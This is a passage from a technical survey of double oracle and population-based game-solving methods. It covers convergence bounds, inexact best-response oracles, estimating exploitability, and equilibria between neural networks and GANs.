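where K₁ and K₂ are the sizes of the two final populations.

The bound does not include the number of strategies in the game, but K can be just as large, as Dinh and colleagues acknowledge. They expect K to depend on the size of the equilibrium support, and list 15 games in which that support is small. For example, the support contains 3 of the 888 strategies in a table of StarCraft agents, and 23 of the 1,470 in a table of Connect Four strategies. In games with random payoffs and a fixed support size, K levelled off as they added strategies. But this relationship does not hold in general, because the bigger-number game has a one-strategy equilibrium that double oracle takes many iterations to reach. Dinh and colleagues leave bounding K as an open problem.

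### Virtual double oracle

Virtual Double Oracle, introduced in the previous section, keeps the old weights instead of restarting. This replaces the ln K term in the bound with a constant if adding strategies does not increase the bound too much.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, two strategies have weights 2 and 1, and a new strategy is added with a reconstructed weight of 3, the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. The player then uses the three with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, which keeps the old 2:1 ratio. A restart would give each strategy probability 1/3 and discard what the player had learned. The penalty for an addition is the logarithm of the factor by which it increases the total weight. The total doubles from 3 to 6 in this example, so the penalty is ln 2, about 0.69. If the new strategy were played 90 per cent of the time, the penalty would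 be ln 10, about 2.3.

The guarantee assumes that the ratio of total cost to population size is bounded. Wang and colleagues measured this ratio in six settings, and its highest value in each ranged from 0.71 in three-card Kuhn poker to 3.96 in random games with 250 strategies per player. For K = 100, ln K is about 4.6, so the new guarantee is only slightly better than the old one at the highest measured ratio. These runs used a fixed learning rate rather than the one specified in the theorem.

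A discounted version divides the influence of the reconstructed history by a number β. Setting β = 1 gives the original method, and a very large β is close to a restart with equal weights. The table shows half the exploitability gap after 200 oracle calls per player, with exact best responses and payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

| Game | Online double oracle | Virtual double oracle | Discounted version | Double oracle |
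|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Leduc poker, eight cards | 0.0139 | 0.0078 | 0.0082 | 0.0050 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Colonel Blotto, 66 strategies | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| Liar's Dice, five-sided dice | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |

Virtual double oracle beat online double oracle in five of the six games but did much worse in Colonel Blotto. The discounted version beat online double oracle in all six, but Wang and colleagues chose β for each game after seeing the results. Ordinary double oracle, which solves every restricted game exactly, had the smallest gap in every game. These experiments give no reason to replace ordinary double oracle when a linear program can solve the restricted game and oracle calls take most of the computation.

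Dinh and colleagues had found that online double oracle was better than ordinary double oracle. But in their 15 matrix games, they solved ordinary double oracle's restricted games by multiplicative weights and counted every inner step, which made ordinary double oracle look slow. They also reported that the online method needed fewer oracle calls on Kuhn and Leduc poker. The table does not support this, although Wang and colleagues tested a slightly different version of the online method.

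Errors in the oracle made the reconstructed history less reliable. When Wang and colleagues replaced each action of the best response with a random one 10 per cent of the time, virtual double oracle's figure in Leduc poker rose to 0.031, compared with 0.022 for online double oracle. A discount of β = 50 lowered virtual double oracle's figure to 0.017.

### What these rates mean in a continuous game

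Both papers prove their rates for finite strategy sets, where K has an upper limit. With continuous strategies, K can grow throughout the run, so the online double oracle bound approaches zero only if K ln K grows more slowly than T.

This condition can fail even in the simple polynomial game from the earlier sections, where player 1's best response is a quarter of the average of 5y − 2y² over player 2's mixture. This best response changes whenever player 2's weights change, which can happen at every step. Online double oracle can therefore find a new best response and restart at almost every step. K is then close to T, and the bound is above 1 and keeps rising, although play may still improve.

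A second version from Dinh and colleagues avoids this problem. It adds a response only if the response would have earned at least √τ more than every strategy in the population over a window of τ steps. This adds √(K/T) to each player's part of the bound. The packing argument then limits K. If the payoff is L-Lipschitz, the new strategy must be at least 1/(L√τ) away from all the old ones. A strategy added after a short window must therefore be far from the others, and a compact set has room for only a few strategies that far apart.

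If each player chooses one number between 0 and 1 and L = 1, at most √τ + 1 windows can end within τ steps. In a run of a million steps, K is then at most 145, and the gap of the average strategies is at most about 0.06. With s coordinates, the bound on the gap falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(s + 2)). Halving it takes about 8 times as many steps for one coordinate and about 4,000 times as many for ten. The size of the strategy set does not appear in the formula for the rate, but it still affects the bound through K.

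The bound for virtual double oracle also leaves out strategies not yet found, and these can account for the whole exploitability gap. In the clipped-difference game, for example, a lead of 0.01 wins outright. If 0.5 is the highest number in either population and both players choose it, neither can gain by switching to another number in the populations, so the gap that the theorem covers is zero. In the full game, each player could gain 1 by switching to 0.51, so the exploitability gap is 2.

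### Are there only finitely many "effective" policies?

Researchers who work on trained policies sometimes dismiss the difficulty with infinite strategy sets. In *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that some games have continuous policy spaces but assert that "the number of effective policies is finite". They do not define "effective", and whether the claim is true depends on what that word means.

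If effective policies are those needed for an exact equilibrium, the claim is false in general. Gross's game, described earlier, is a counterexample because its only equilibrium spreads probability over uncountably many strategies. If they are the policies that the algorithm finds, the polynomial game is a counterexample for ordinary double oracle, which keeps finding new numbers when the tolerance is zero. If they are the policies needed for an ε-equilibrium, Adam and colleagues proved the claim for continuous games, but the number of policies can grow without limit as ε shrinks.

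The method resembles the turn-taking algorithm. One player trains a new network with every policy available, while the opponent adjusts the weights on a fixed population. The method therefore does not need to simulate a full payoff table. If the players solve each half-restricted game exactly, the restricted player's guarantee in the full game never gets worse as the population grows.

Zhou and colleagues give two bounds. The first, a regret bound, compares the restricted player only with the policies already in the population. The second is a rate of convergence to an equilibrium of the half-restricted game:

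$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big[(K+1)K/2\big]}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big[(N+1)N/2\big]}{2T}}$$

N is the number of policies in the full set, so the bound is infinite for a continuous set. Limited computer precision makes N finite. Because N appears inside a logarithm, even a network with a million 32-bit weights would need only about two billion steps to bring the second term down to 0.1. But a rate of this form requires the unrestricted player to learn as well as a method that tracks all N policies, which reinforcement learning on a neural network does not guarantee.

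### Assuming a small set of good strategies

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that only a few strategies matter. A player has N strategies, of which an unknown set of r are good. Every good strategy earns at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and every other strategy earns at most ρ < 1. The motivating example is a debate between AI systems, in which only a tiny fraction of all possible texts are grammatical and relevant arguments.

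Under this assumption, every best response to a mixture is a good strategy, so a method that adds best responses can add at most r strategies. Buzaglo and colleagues use this to show that swap regret after T steps is at most of order √(T r³ ln r), which does not depend on N. Swap regret is how much more a player could have earned by consistently replacing each strategy with another of their choice. If every player has low swap regret, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from the strategy that a shared random signal recommends.

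A combined algorithm also keeps ordinary regret at order √(T ln N) even if the game has no hidden set, but this guarantee still needs a finite N. To avoid the running time that Hazan and Koren's lower bound would impose, Buzaglo and colleagues use a stronger oracle, which finds the best response after adding random noise to the payoff of every strategy.

The assumption is restrictive in zero-sum games. If both players had good and bad strategies in this sense, both would earn more by switching from bad to good, which is impossible because one player's gain is the other's loss. So at most one player can have a hidden set that excludes any strategies. In the bigger-number game, neither player has such a set, because every number above 0 beats some numbers and every number except the highest loses to others.

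More generally, the assumption fails whenever a strategy set is an interval or a box and the payoff is continuous, because the payoff cannot go from ρ to 1 without taking the values in between. Either every strategy is good or none is, so there cannot be a finite hidden set. This applies to image perturbations in a box with a smooth loss and to real-valued network weights with a continuous payoff.

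## Inexact best responses and what the reported gap then means

The convergence theorem for compact strategy sets assumes exact best responses, but most oracles for continuous strategies are searches that can miss the best response. If the search has a known error, the theorem still holds with a slightly larger gap. If the error is unknown, the algorithm still stops, but it can report a gap of zero when its strategies are far from any equilibrium.

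### How the oracle's error enters the gap

Let (p, q) be the restricted equilibrium, and let x̂ and ŷ be the responses that the oracles find. The reported gap is U(x̂, q) − U(p, ŷ). Suppose that each response is within δ of the best:

$$U(\hat x,q)\ge\max_{x\in X}U(x,q)-\delta,\qquad U(p,\hat y)\le\min_{y\in Y}U(p,y)+\delta$$

The true gap is the maximum minus the minimum. The maximum is at most U(x̂, q) + δ and the minimum is at least U(p, ŷ) − δ, so

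$$\text{reported gap}\;\le\;\text{gap}\;\le\;\text{reported gap}+2\delta$$

The left inequality holds because no response can beat the best one. If the two oracles have different errors, the sum of those errors replaces 2δ. With δ = 0.02, for example, a user who wants a true gap of at most 0.1 has to continue until the reported gap is at most 0.06.

The same errors widen the bounds on the value of the game to U(p, ŷ) − δ below and U(x̂, q) + δ above.

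Dinh and colleagues prove a corresponding lemma for finite games, that double oracle ends at an ε-equilibrium if every response is within ε of the best. The termination proof for exact oracles carries over, except that when no new strategy appears, the best response may still improve on the restricted equilibrium by up to ε. They write out the proof for one player's oracle and leave the other to symmetry. Each player may gain up to ε, so the gap can be as large as 2ε, which agrees with the inequality above when the reported gap is zero. In their online version, a player's average regret after T steps is at most √(K ln K / 2T) + ε, so the oracle's error again adds to the bound only once.

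Errors do not build up over the rounds because the inequality involves only the responses to the final pair. A user can therefore use a fast, unreliable oracle for most of the run and call a slow, exact one only when the fast one stops finding improvements. If the exact oracle finds a better response, the algorithm adds it and continues.

### Why a weak oracle still stops

The packing bound on the number of rounds requires only a response that gains more than half the tolerance, not necessarily a best response. If the algorithm stops when the reported gap is at most some positive τ, every earlier round produces such a response, so the same argument applies with τ in place of ε.

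Double oracle therefore stops after finitely many rounds with any oracle, and the bound on the number of rounds is the same as for an exact oracle. If the oracle's error is at most δ, the final gap is at most τ + 2δ. This extends the lemma for finite games to compact strategy sets. If nothing is known about δ, stopping does not bound the gap. In the extreme case, an oracle that always returns the player's starting strategy makes the algorithm stop in the first round with a reported gap of zero.

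### A local oracle that misses the higher peak

Let both players choose a number from −1 to 1, and let player 1 receive u(x, y) = h(x) + y², where

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}\sin^2(\pi x) & \text{if } x\le 0\\ 2\sin^2(\pi x) & \text{if } x>0\end{cases}$$

The function h has a peak of height 1 at x = −0.5 and a peak of height 2 at x = 0.5, with a valley at 0 between them. Player 2 should always choose 0. At equilibrium, player 1 chooses 0.5 and the value is 2.

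Suppose the players start at x = −0.5 and y = 0, and that both oracles follow the slope of the payoff from the current strategy. The slope is zero at both points, so the oracles return −0.5 and 0. The reported gap is 1 − 1 = 0 and the algorithm stops. But player 1 could earn 2 by switching to 0.5, so the true gap is 1. The reported bounds on the value, both equal to 1, are also wrong.

Gradient ascent from any point between −1 and 0 converges to −0.5, so small changes to the starting point don't help. A random start in the whole interval reaches the higher peak half the time, so ten independent starts all miss it with a probability of about one in a thousand. Random restarts work here because the higher peak attracts half the interval. If each of 20 coordinates had to start in the correct half, only about one start in a million would succeed, and 1,000 starts would all fail 99.9 per cent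 of the time.

In a real game, the user does not know what share of random starts would find an improvement. If n random starts all fail, the user can be 95 per cent confident that this share is at most about 3/n. This bound does not limit how large the improvement could be.

### Which oracles have an error bound

The payoff of the response found by any search is a lower bound on the best payoff. Bounding the error also requires an upper bound on the best payoff. The methods below differ mainly in whether they provide this upper bound.

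| Oracle | Requirement | Bound on its error |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with spacing s | a Lipschitz constant L | Ls/2 |
| Mixed-integer programming | an exact reformulation of the payoff | the solver's remaining optimality gap |
| Semidefinite programming | a polynomial payoff | the certified upper bound minus the payoff found |
| Linear programming in sequence form | a finite game tree and perfect recall | zero, up to rounding |
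| Gradient ascent with restarts | slopes | none |
| Reinforcement learning | a simulator | none |

**Grids.** If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, every strategy in a box is within s/2 of a grid point, and moving to that point changes the payoff by at most Ls/2. In the two-peak game, the slope of h never exceeds 2π, so a grid of 201 points has an error of at most 0.032 and would have found the higher peak. The bound is often well above the actual error. In the polynomial game from the earlier sections, 1,001 points per player give error bounds of 0.011 and 0.010, but player 1's actual loss is at most 0.000002 because the payoff is flat near its peak. Beyond a few dimensions, a grid needs too many points to be practical.

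A **mixed-integer programming** solver keeps the best response found so far and an upper bound on the payoff of any response. The difference between that bound and the payoff of the best response found is a valid δ, even if the user stops the search early. This guarantee holds for the original game only if the program represents the payoff exactly. Adam and colleagues achieve this for continuous Colonel Blotto because its payoff is piecewise linear.

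**Semidefinite programming.** Adam and colleagues mention this method for polynomial games but give no error bound for it. The bound comes from writing the difference between a proposed maximum and the payoff as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. In round 3 of the polynomial game, player 2 mixes 0 and 1 equally, and player 1's best response is 3/8, which earns −7/32. The identity

$$-\tfrac{7}{32}-\left(-2x^2+\tfrac32x-\tfrac12\right)=2\left(x-\tfrac38\right)^2$$

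proves that no other number earns more. Semidefinite programming searches for such identities automatically. For a polynomial in one variable on an interval, suitable identities always give the exact maximum. With several variables, an identity of limited degree may give an upper bound that is too high. Allowing a higher degree can lower it, but the computation grows quickly. With 20 variables, the main matrix has 231 rows for identities of degree 4 and 10,626 for degree 8.

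**Linear programming in sequence form** is an exact oracle for finite games in which players act move by move and never forget what they knew. It uses one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions instead of each complete plan. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, applies it to three-player Kuhn poker. With a five-card deck, each player has 40 action sequences but about a million complete plans. Because the opponents' strategies are fixed, the payoff is linear in the variables even with three players.

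**Gradient ascent and reinforcement learning.** Neither method gives an upper bound on the best payoff, and neither do most attacks on image classifiers. Restarts improve the chance of finding a good response but don't bound the error, as the two-peak game shows. Reinforcement learning can also stop training too early or fail to explore a useful line of play.

### An oracle with no bound: capture the flag

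*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* uses a trained network as the defence's oracle. The defenders all follow one fixed rule, and the network chooses which parts of the map each of them can see. The paper states that its solution would be an ε-equilibrium if the network were known to be within ε of the best choice, but that it has no such bound.

They therefore stop when the value of the restricted game changes by less than a set amount and the attackers have added no new policy. In their first experiment, on a map with 12 locations, the value stayed at one captured flag after the first expansion because the attackers had found a policy that beat the new defence. A rule based only on the value could have stopped at that point, but the defence later reduced the value to zero.

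If the outcome is zero captures, the side minimizing captures cannot improve, because the number cannot be negative. If the attackers' exact oracle also finds no improvement, the pair is an equilibrium, provided the payoffs are accurate.

The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee for other outcomes. If the attackers cannot gain and the restricted value is 0.5 captures, the defence can gain at most 0.5, and so the gap is no larger than that. On a street map with 100 locations, the final value averaged 0.5 captures over ten random starting positions with one defensive rule and 0.6 with another. In some trials the method found no improvement over full visibility, and for some of these the authors say they cannot tell whether the network missed a better choice or none existed.

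This check works in any game with bounded payoffs. If no strategy can earn more than 1, a response that earns 0.9 is within 0.1 of the best, however the user found it. The check is least useful when the game's value lies well inside the range of possible payoffs, as it does in most symmetric games.

### Errors in the payoff table

PSRO estimates payoffs by simulation, so the payoff table contains errors. Suppose every estimate Û is within η of the true payoff, and (p, q) is an equilibrium of the estimated restricted game. Then no strategy in player 1's population has a true payoff above Û(p, q) + η against q, and no strategy in player 2's population holds player 1's true payoff below Û(p, q) − η when player 1 plays p. The gap within the populations is therefore at most 2η.

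If the payoffs of the new responses are also within η, the full gap satisfies

$$\text{reported gap}-2\eta\;\le\;\text{gap}\;\le\;\text{reported gap}+2\delta+2\eta$$

With noisy payoffs, the reported gap is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true gap. Noise can also make an old strategy look like an improvement, but the packing argument still guarantees that the algorithm stops if the tolerance is above 4η.

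Hoeffding's inequality tells us how many games are enough. It limits the chance that an average of independent results is far from its expected value, and it assumes only that the results lie in a known range. For payoffs between −1 and 1, a table with M entries, and a permitted failure probability α, the number of games per entry should be at least

$$n=\frac{2}{\eta^2}\,\ln\frac{2M}{\alpha}$$

Two populations of 100 policies produce a table of 10,000 entries. For an error of at most 0.05 in every entry with 95 per cent confidence, n is 10,320 games per entry, or about 103 million games for the whole table. Halving the error quadruples n. The number of entries, M, affects n much less because it appears inside a logarithm.

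The capture-the-flag experiments used 20 games to estimate each payoff entry, and 100 to re-evaluate the defences that appeared in the final mixture. With two attackers, the payoff runs from 0 to 2, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in a single entry to 0.61 with 20 games and 0.27 with 100, at 95 per cent confidence. The paper justifies the small samples on the grounds that its policies are largely deterministic. If so, the actual errors are much smaller, since the inequality allows for the most variable results possible. Even so, if 20 independent games produce no captures, the chance of a capture could still be as high as 14 per cent at the same confidence level. With 100 games, this falls to 3 per cent.

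Checking the final gap takes far fewer games than filling the table, because it requires only two payoffs, U(x̂, q) and U(p, ŷ). About 3,500 games for each payoff are enough for an error of 0.05 in both. These games must be separate from the ones used to choose the best exploiter, because the exploiter with the highest score may have been lucky. For example, if ten exploiters that in truth gain nothing are each scored over 100 games that end in +1 or −1 with equal probability, the best of the ten will appear to gain about 0.15 on average.

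### Learned estimates of exploitability

Researchers often evaluate a finished strategy by training an exploiter, an opponent trained only to beat it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) presents a general method for training one. The exploiter looks ahead by simulating many continuations of the game, guided by a neural network that predicts their outcomes. In games with hidden information, it is given the strategy being tested and uses it to calculate how likely each hidden state is.

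The exploiter was first tested where the exact answer was known. It achieved at least 95 per cent of the exact value against random opponents in most games, and between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent against approximate equilibrium strategies in seven small games. But those strategies came from only ten iterations of an equilibrium solver, so they were still quite exploitable. Closer to equilibrium, the exact value is smaller, so a small absolute error is a large percentage of it.

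The method fared worse against some very simple opponents. In a version of no-limit Texas hold'em, it achieved only 77 per cent of the benchmark against a player that always raises, although that benchmark is an upper limit and may be too high. Equally large weaknesses can also take different amounts of training to find. In a small poker game, a player that always folds and a rough equilibrium strategy had almost the same exact exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the second, which would therefore have looked much safer after a short training run.

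The results for Go show how far an estimate can fall below the true value. The exploiter won about 20 per cent of games against one version of the Go program AlphaZero and about 40 per cent against another. The researchers then trained it on a curriculum, starting with opponents that used only one simulation and working up to the full 800. Its success rate against the same agents rose to around 90 per cent.

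The other version beat the one that lost 20 per cent in about 77 per cent of their games, which is a much stronger lower bound on how often that version can be beaten. Timbers and colleagues had concluded from the first figures that it was the less exploitable of the two. Both early figures were also below the 50 per cent that a copy of the agent would win against it if they took turns to move first.

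*NashDreamer* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to detect failed searches. If an exploiter earns less than the evaluated strategy earns against itself, the search has failed, and the paper marks the result. It trains ten exploiters for 3,000 steps each and reports the best, and no result in its main table is marked. However, a search can pass this test and still miss a better response. In the two-peak game, gradient ascent passes because it matches the current payoff exactly, but it misses a gain of 1.

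Agreement between exploiters is also weak evidence if they search in similar ways. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three kinds of exploiter and reports the largest gain that any of them finds. The two weaker ones recovered at least 97 per cent of that gain in two settings and 94 per cent in a third. Further training changed the results by less than 1 per cent, which suggests that more of the same training would find little. But three gradient methods that started on the left of the two-peak game would also agree perfectly, so the paper is right to call its figure a lower bound.

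Simpler estimates can depend heavily on their settings. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes local best response, a poker method that looks one action ahead and assumes that both players then check or call until the end of the hand. Timbers and colleagues cite a case in which its result against one fixed strategy varied from −867 to 46 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bets it could consider. A negative result means that the method lost money. Against the poker program Slumbot, it won 522 or 763 when it could bet freely, but about 4,000 when it had to check or call for the first two rounds. Removing options cannot help a true best response, so the first two figures were far too low. The newer exploiter won 1,259 against a reconstruction of Slumbot.

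A falling estimate is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of a program for Liar's Poker, and the exploiters' reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against the later versions. This may mean that the program became harder to beat, or only that its weaknesses became harder to find. A high estimate is more informative. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fresh exploiters won about 94 per cent of bouts against agents trained in a league for a fighting game, which shows that those agents have a serious weakness.

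Using the estimate as a training target adds another risk. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) train strategies to reduce an estimate of exploitability while training the responses used in that estimate to increase it. One version uses a network that predicts a best response from the current strategies. The strategies can then lower the estimate either by becoming harder to exploit or by moving to places where the network responds badly, and distinguishing the two requires an independent exploiter.

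The other version keeps several candidate responses for each player and uses the best. In some games one candidate was always the best, so the others were never trained, and the set was no better than a single response. Martin and Sandholm fixed this by training every candidate, with more weight on the better ones. This keeps the search broader but still gives no bound on its error.

### A procedure for judging a result

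1. Use an exact or certified oracle for the final check if one exists, even if it was too slow to use in every round. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures its agents by linear programming in sequence form, which avoids sampling error as well as search error.
2. Otherwise, train new exploiters from scratch against the final mixtures. Give them more computing time than the training oracle had, and use at least one different kind of method, such as a tree search if the oracle used gradients. An exploiter of the same kind is likely to miss the same responses.
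3. Use several random starts, and include every ready-made opponent: strategies from other runs, simple hand-written rules and copies of the evaluated strategy.
4. Test the exploiters on a small version of the game or on weak opponents with known exploitability. Increase the training budget until the result stops rising, and treat any exploiter that does worse than a copy of the evaluated strategy as a failed search.
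5. Choose the best exploiter for each player, score both in new games, and subtract the sampling error. If the gain is still above the tolerance, add the exploiters to the populations and resume double oracle.
6. Without a certified bound, report the result as a lower bound: "the gap is at least 0.08", not "the gap is 0.08". List the exploiters, their training budgets and the number of games.
7. Say how the figure combines the players' gains. If they are 0.03 and 0.05, the exploitability gap is 0.08. Ganzfried would report the larger gain, 0.05, and *Modular Discovery* the average, 0.04.

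## When the strategies are neural networks

A neural network can be described by its weights or by the function they compute. The convergence theorem for compact strategy sets applies directly to the weights. If every weight lies between −R and R, the strategy set is a closed box and therefore compact. If the activation functions are continuous and the payoff varies continuously with the networks' outputs, the payoff also varies continuously with the weights. Glicksberg's theorem then guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and double oracle with exact best responses reaches an ε-equilibrium for any ε > 0.

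In practice, nobody can compute an exact best response over millions of weights. The packing bound on the number of rounds is also too large to be useful with that many weights, and slopes can be far steeper than the 1 assumed earlier. In a chain of ten units with weights up to 100, the output can be the product of all ten weights, so its slope in any one weight can reach 100⁹.

### Weights and the functions they compute

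Many settings of the weights compute the same function. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orderings. As with the duplicated interval in the section on compact sets, the mixtures can keep moving between these equivalent networks while the gap tends to zero. Therefore only a best response's payoff, not its weights, can show whether it is new.

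Averaging two networks' weights also doesn't generally average the functions they compute. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes f(x) = x, with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1. Swapping its two units gives input weights −1 and 1 and output weights −1 and 1, and the network still computes x. Averaging the two sets of weights gives all zeros, so the resulting network computes 0. If the payoff rewards outputs close to x, both original networks get the highest possible payoff and the averaged network gets less, so the payoff is not concave in the weights.

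Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that such problems are general. For almost all activation functions, the functions that one architecture can compute form a highly non-convex set, so the average of two of them may need a larger network. However close two functions are, there are usually no weights for them that are also close.

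### What unbounded weights add

Without a limit on the weights, the strategy set is not compact, and a best response may not exist. Suppose a classifier with a single weight w outputs 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) as the probability that x is real. All real data are at x = 1 and all fakes at x = −1. The classifier's score, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answers, is −2 ln(1 + e^(−w)). This rises towards 0 as w grows but never reaches it, so there is no best response. If w can be at most R, the best response is w = R, and for R = 10 its score is within 0.0001 of 0.

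In this example the limit costs almost nothing, whereas in the larger-integer game it determined the answer.

Bounding the weights also makes the set of functions closed. Petersen and colleagues show that without a bound, for all activation functions in common use, networks of a fixed size can get arbitrarily close in average error to a function that no network of that size computes. For example, ReLU(nx) − ReLU(nx − 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1/n. As n grows, it approaches a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, which no ReLU network can compute because ReLU networks are continuous.

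### Payoffs that are linear in the functions

Some games that look hopeless in terms of weights have a simple payoff in terms of functions. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, build on this. One of their examples is the Wasserstein GAN, a type of generative adversarial network. A generator G turns random noise into fake data, and a discriminator D, the classifier of the earlier sections, gives each item a score. The discriminator receives

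$$u(D,G)=\text{average of }D\text{ on real data}-\text{average of }D\text{ on data from }G$$

The discriminator's slope may be at most 1, so it cannot improve its payoff indefinitely by scaling up its scores. The payoff is "bilinear", meaning linear in both the discriminator's function and the generator's distribution. Averaging two discriminators averages their payoffs, and so does drawing half the fake data from each of two generators. However, the payoff is neither concave nor convex in the networks' weights.

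The same holds for Colonel Blotto when each player's network turns random noise into a division of the army, because the payoff is linear in the two resulting distributions. In a game with several moves, the network has to draw its random input once, at the start. For example, if a player wins by making the same move twice, picking either "always left" or "always right" before the game wins every time, while averaging the two policies' action probabilities at each step wins only half the time.

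The original GAN scores the discriminator D with logarithms, and its payoff is concave in D and linear in the generator's distribution. These properties are enough for Sion's minimax theorem to give the game a value once the players may use averages and mixtures of networks, but the rest of the argument by Gidel and colleagues needs a bilinear payoff.

### How many networks an equilibrium needs

Let both players' networks have p weights between −R and R. Let L be the slope of the payoff in the weights, and let D now be the most that a player can change the payoff by switching networks against a fixed opponent. Gidel and colleagues show that each player can get within ε of the value by mixing at most

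$$K=\frac{4D^2p}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4LR\sqrt p}{\epsilon}$$

networks in equal proportions.

The proof starts from an exact equilibrium mixture, which may involve infinitely many networks, and draws K of them at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample's average payoff against any one opponent is very unlikely to be far from the mixture's. There are infinitely many opponents, but each is close to one on a grid of about (4LR√p/ε)^p, so the sample only has to be accurate against those on the grid. The K this requires grows with the logarithm of the grid's size, which is about p log(4LR√p/ε). A random sample of that size succeeds with positive probability, so a suitable set of K networks exists.

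The number of networks needed, K, is thus roughly proportional to the number of weights, while the packing bound grows exponentially with the number of weights. Even so, with a million weights, ε = 0.1, R = 100 and D = L = 1, K is about six billion. K counts only the networks in a good final mixture, and double oracle may have to collect many more before it reaches that mixture, as it does in the bigger-number game.

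### Packing a mixture into one wider network

A single network can compute the average of K networks exactly, with any activation function. It consists of the K networks side by side, with their output weights multiplied by 1/K and their outputs added. If the K networks have p weights each, the combined network has Kp weights.

A mixture of generators is harder to represent with a single network, because each item must come from one generator, not a blend of them. Suppose the noise z is uniform between 0 and 1, the first generator returns z/4, and the second returns 3/4 + z/4. To mix them equally, a single network can use the first half of the noise interval for the first generator and the second half for the other, stretching each half to full length. The output must then jump from 1/4 to 3/4 at z = 1/2. A ReLU network is continuous, so it replaces the jump with a steep ramp, and the rare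 noise values that fall on the ramp produce items that neither generator would make.

Gidel and colleagues carry this out for K ReLU generators with one-dimensional noise. The combined network has K(p + 6) weights, and its distribution is within 1/R of the true mixture in total variation distance. The stretching and the ramps require weights up to K times as large as before. Gidel and colleagues leave open whether the construction extends to multidimensional noise, which practical generators use.

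### The main theorem, with numbers

The theorem combines the two results. It starts with a large network of p weights and asks how small the networks inside it must be for K of them to fit. The answer is that each player has a single network with p weights that is approximately optimal against all opponents with up to p_ε weights, where

$$p_\epsilon\ \ge\ C\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{\ln(R\sqrt p/\epsilon)}}$$

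and C is a constant that depends on the game. For p = 10⁶, ε = 0.1 and R = 100, the logarithm is 13.8 and the right-hand side is about 27C. A million-weight network therefore has a guarantee against opponents with about 27C weights.

The appendix gives C = 1/(2D) and puts an extra factor of 4L inside the logarithm. If D = L = 1 and both players choose functions, the guarantee covers opponents with about 13 weights, enough for one input, four hidden units and one output. If either network generates a distribution, the formula subtracts 6, and each opponent weight can be at most R·p_ε/p, which is below 0.001 here. A network with so few weights, all this small, computes a nearly constant function. To cover opponents with 1,000 weights at the same accuracy, the large network would need about eight billion weights.

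These are lower bounds, and a real pair of networks may do far better. The theorem helps explain why a single pair can work in a game whose equilibrium is mixed, but it proves only that a good pair exists and gives no method for finding one. The construction starts from an equilibrium mixture, which is what a solver is meant to compute.

Gidel and colleagues also trained a pair of networks directly on a smooth version of Blotto with three battlefields. Each network had four hidden layers of 16 units and 16-dimensional noise, so the theorem did not cover it. Each player followed the gradient of its own payoff. To test a network, the researchers sampled 5,000 of its allocations and searched for the best reply by gradient ascent. The gain from the reply they found is a lower bound on the gain from the best reply. Over 40 runs, the average gain from the replies they found fell during training.

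### The earlier result for GANs

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, had proved a similar theorem for GANs alone. They assume that a generator can place all its output arbitrarily close to any single point. An infinite mixture of such generators reproduces the real data. By the sampling argument above, on the order of p ln(p/ε)/ε² generators are enough to fool every discriminator with p weights to within ε. In the equilibrium, the discriminator is a single network that always outputs 1/2.

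They also combine the mixture into a single network, with one more layer and on the order of p² ln(p/ε)/ε² weights. This network feeds the noise to all the generators at once, and a small selector picks one at random and switches off the others by sending them a large negative input. Gidel and colleagues use an ordinary fully connected network and cover any bilinear game. In both constructions, resisting opponents with p weights takes roughly p² weights.

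The GAN result also illustrates that when the players are limited, a small equilibrium gap does not guarantee varied images. Arora and colleagues show that a discriminator with p weights cannot distinguish the real distribution from a random sample of about p ln(p/ε)/ε² items drawn from it. A generator that had memorised that many images and produced nothing else would therefore be close to equilibrium.

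### DO-GAN, step by step

Researchers applied population methods to GANs before they applied double oracle. *GANGs* (Oliehoek, van der Pol and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that training finds only the best response its computing budget allows. It defines a resource-bounded equilibrium as a pair of mixtures against which neither player's search finds an improvement, so the reported gap is zero. Its method provably moves towards such a pair without setbacks. In later experiments by Oliehoek and colleagues, the method's solutions were less exploitable than those of ordinary GANs and less prone to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output.

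Aung, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DO-GAN*, applied double oracle itself. Their algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train one generator and one discriminator in the usual way, and store both.
2. Generator oracle: start a new generator from random weights. At each training step, draw a discriminator from the current mixture and adjust the generator to fool it.
3. Discriminator oracle: start a new discriminator from random weights, and train it to separate real images from fakes made by generators drawn from their mixture.
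4. Estimate the new entries of the payoff table from a few batches of data.
5. Solve the table by linear programming to get new mixtures.
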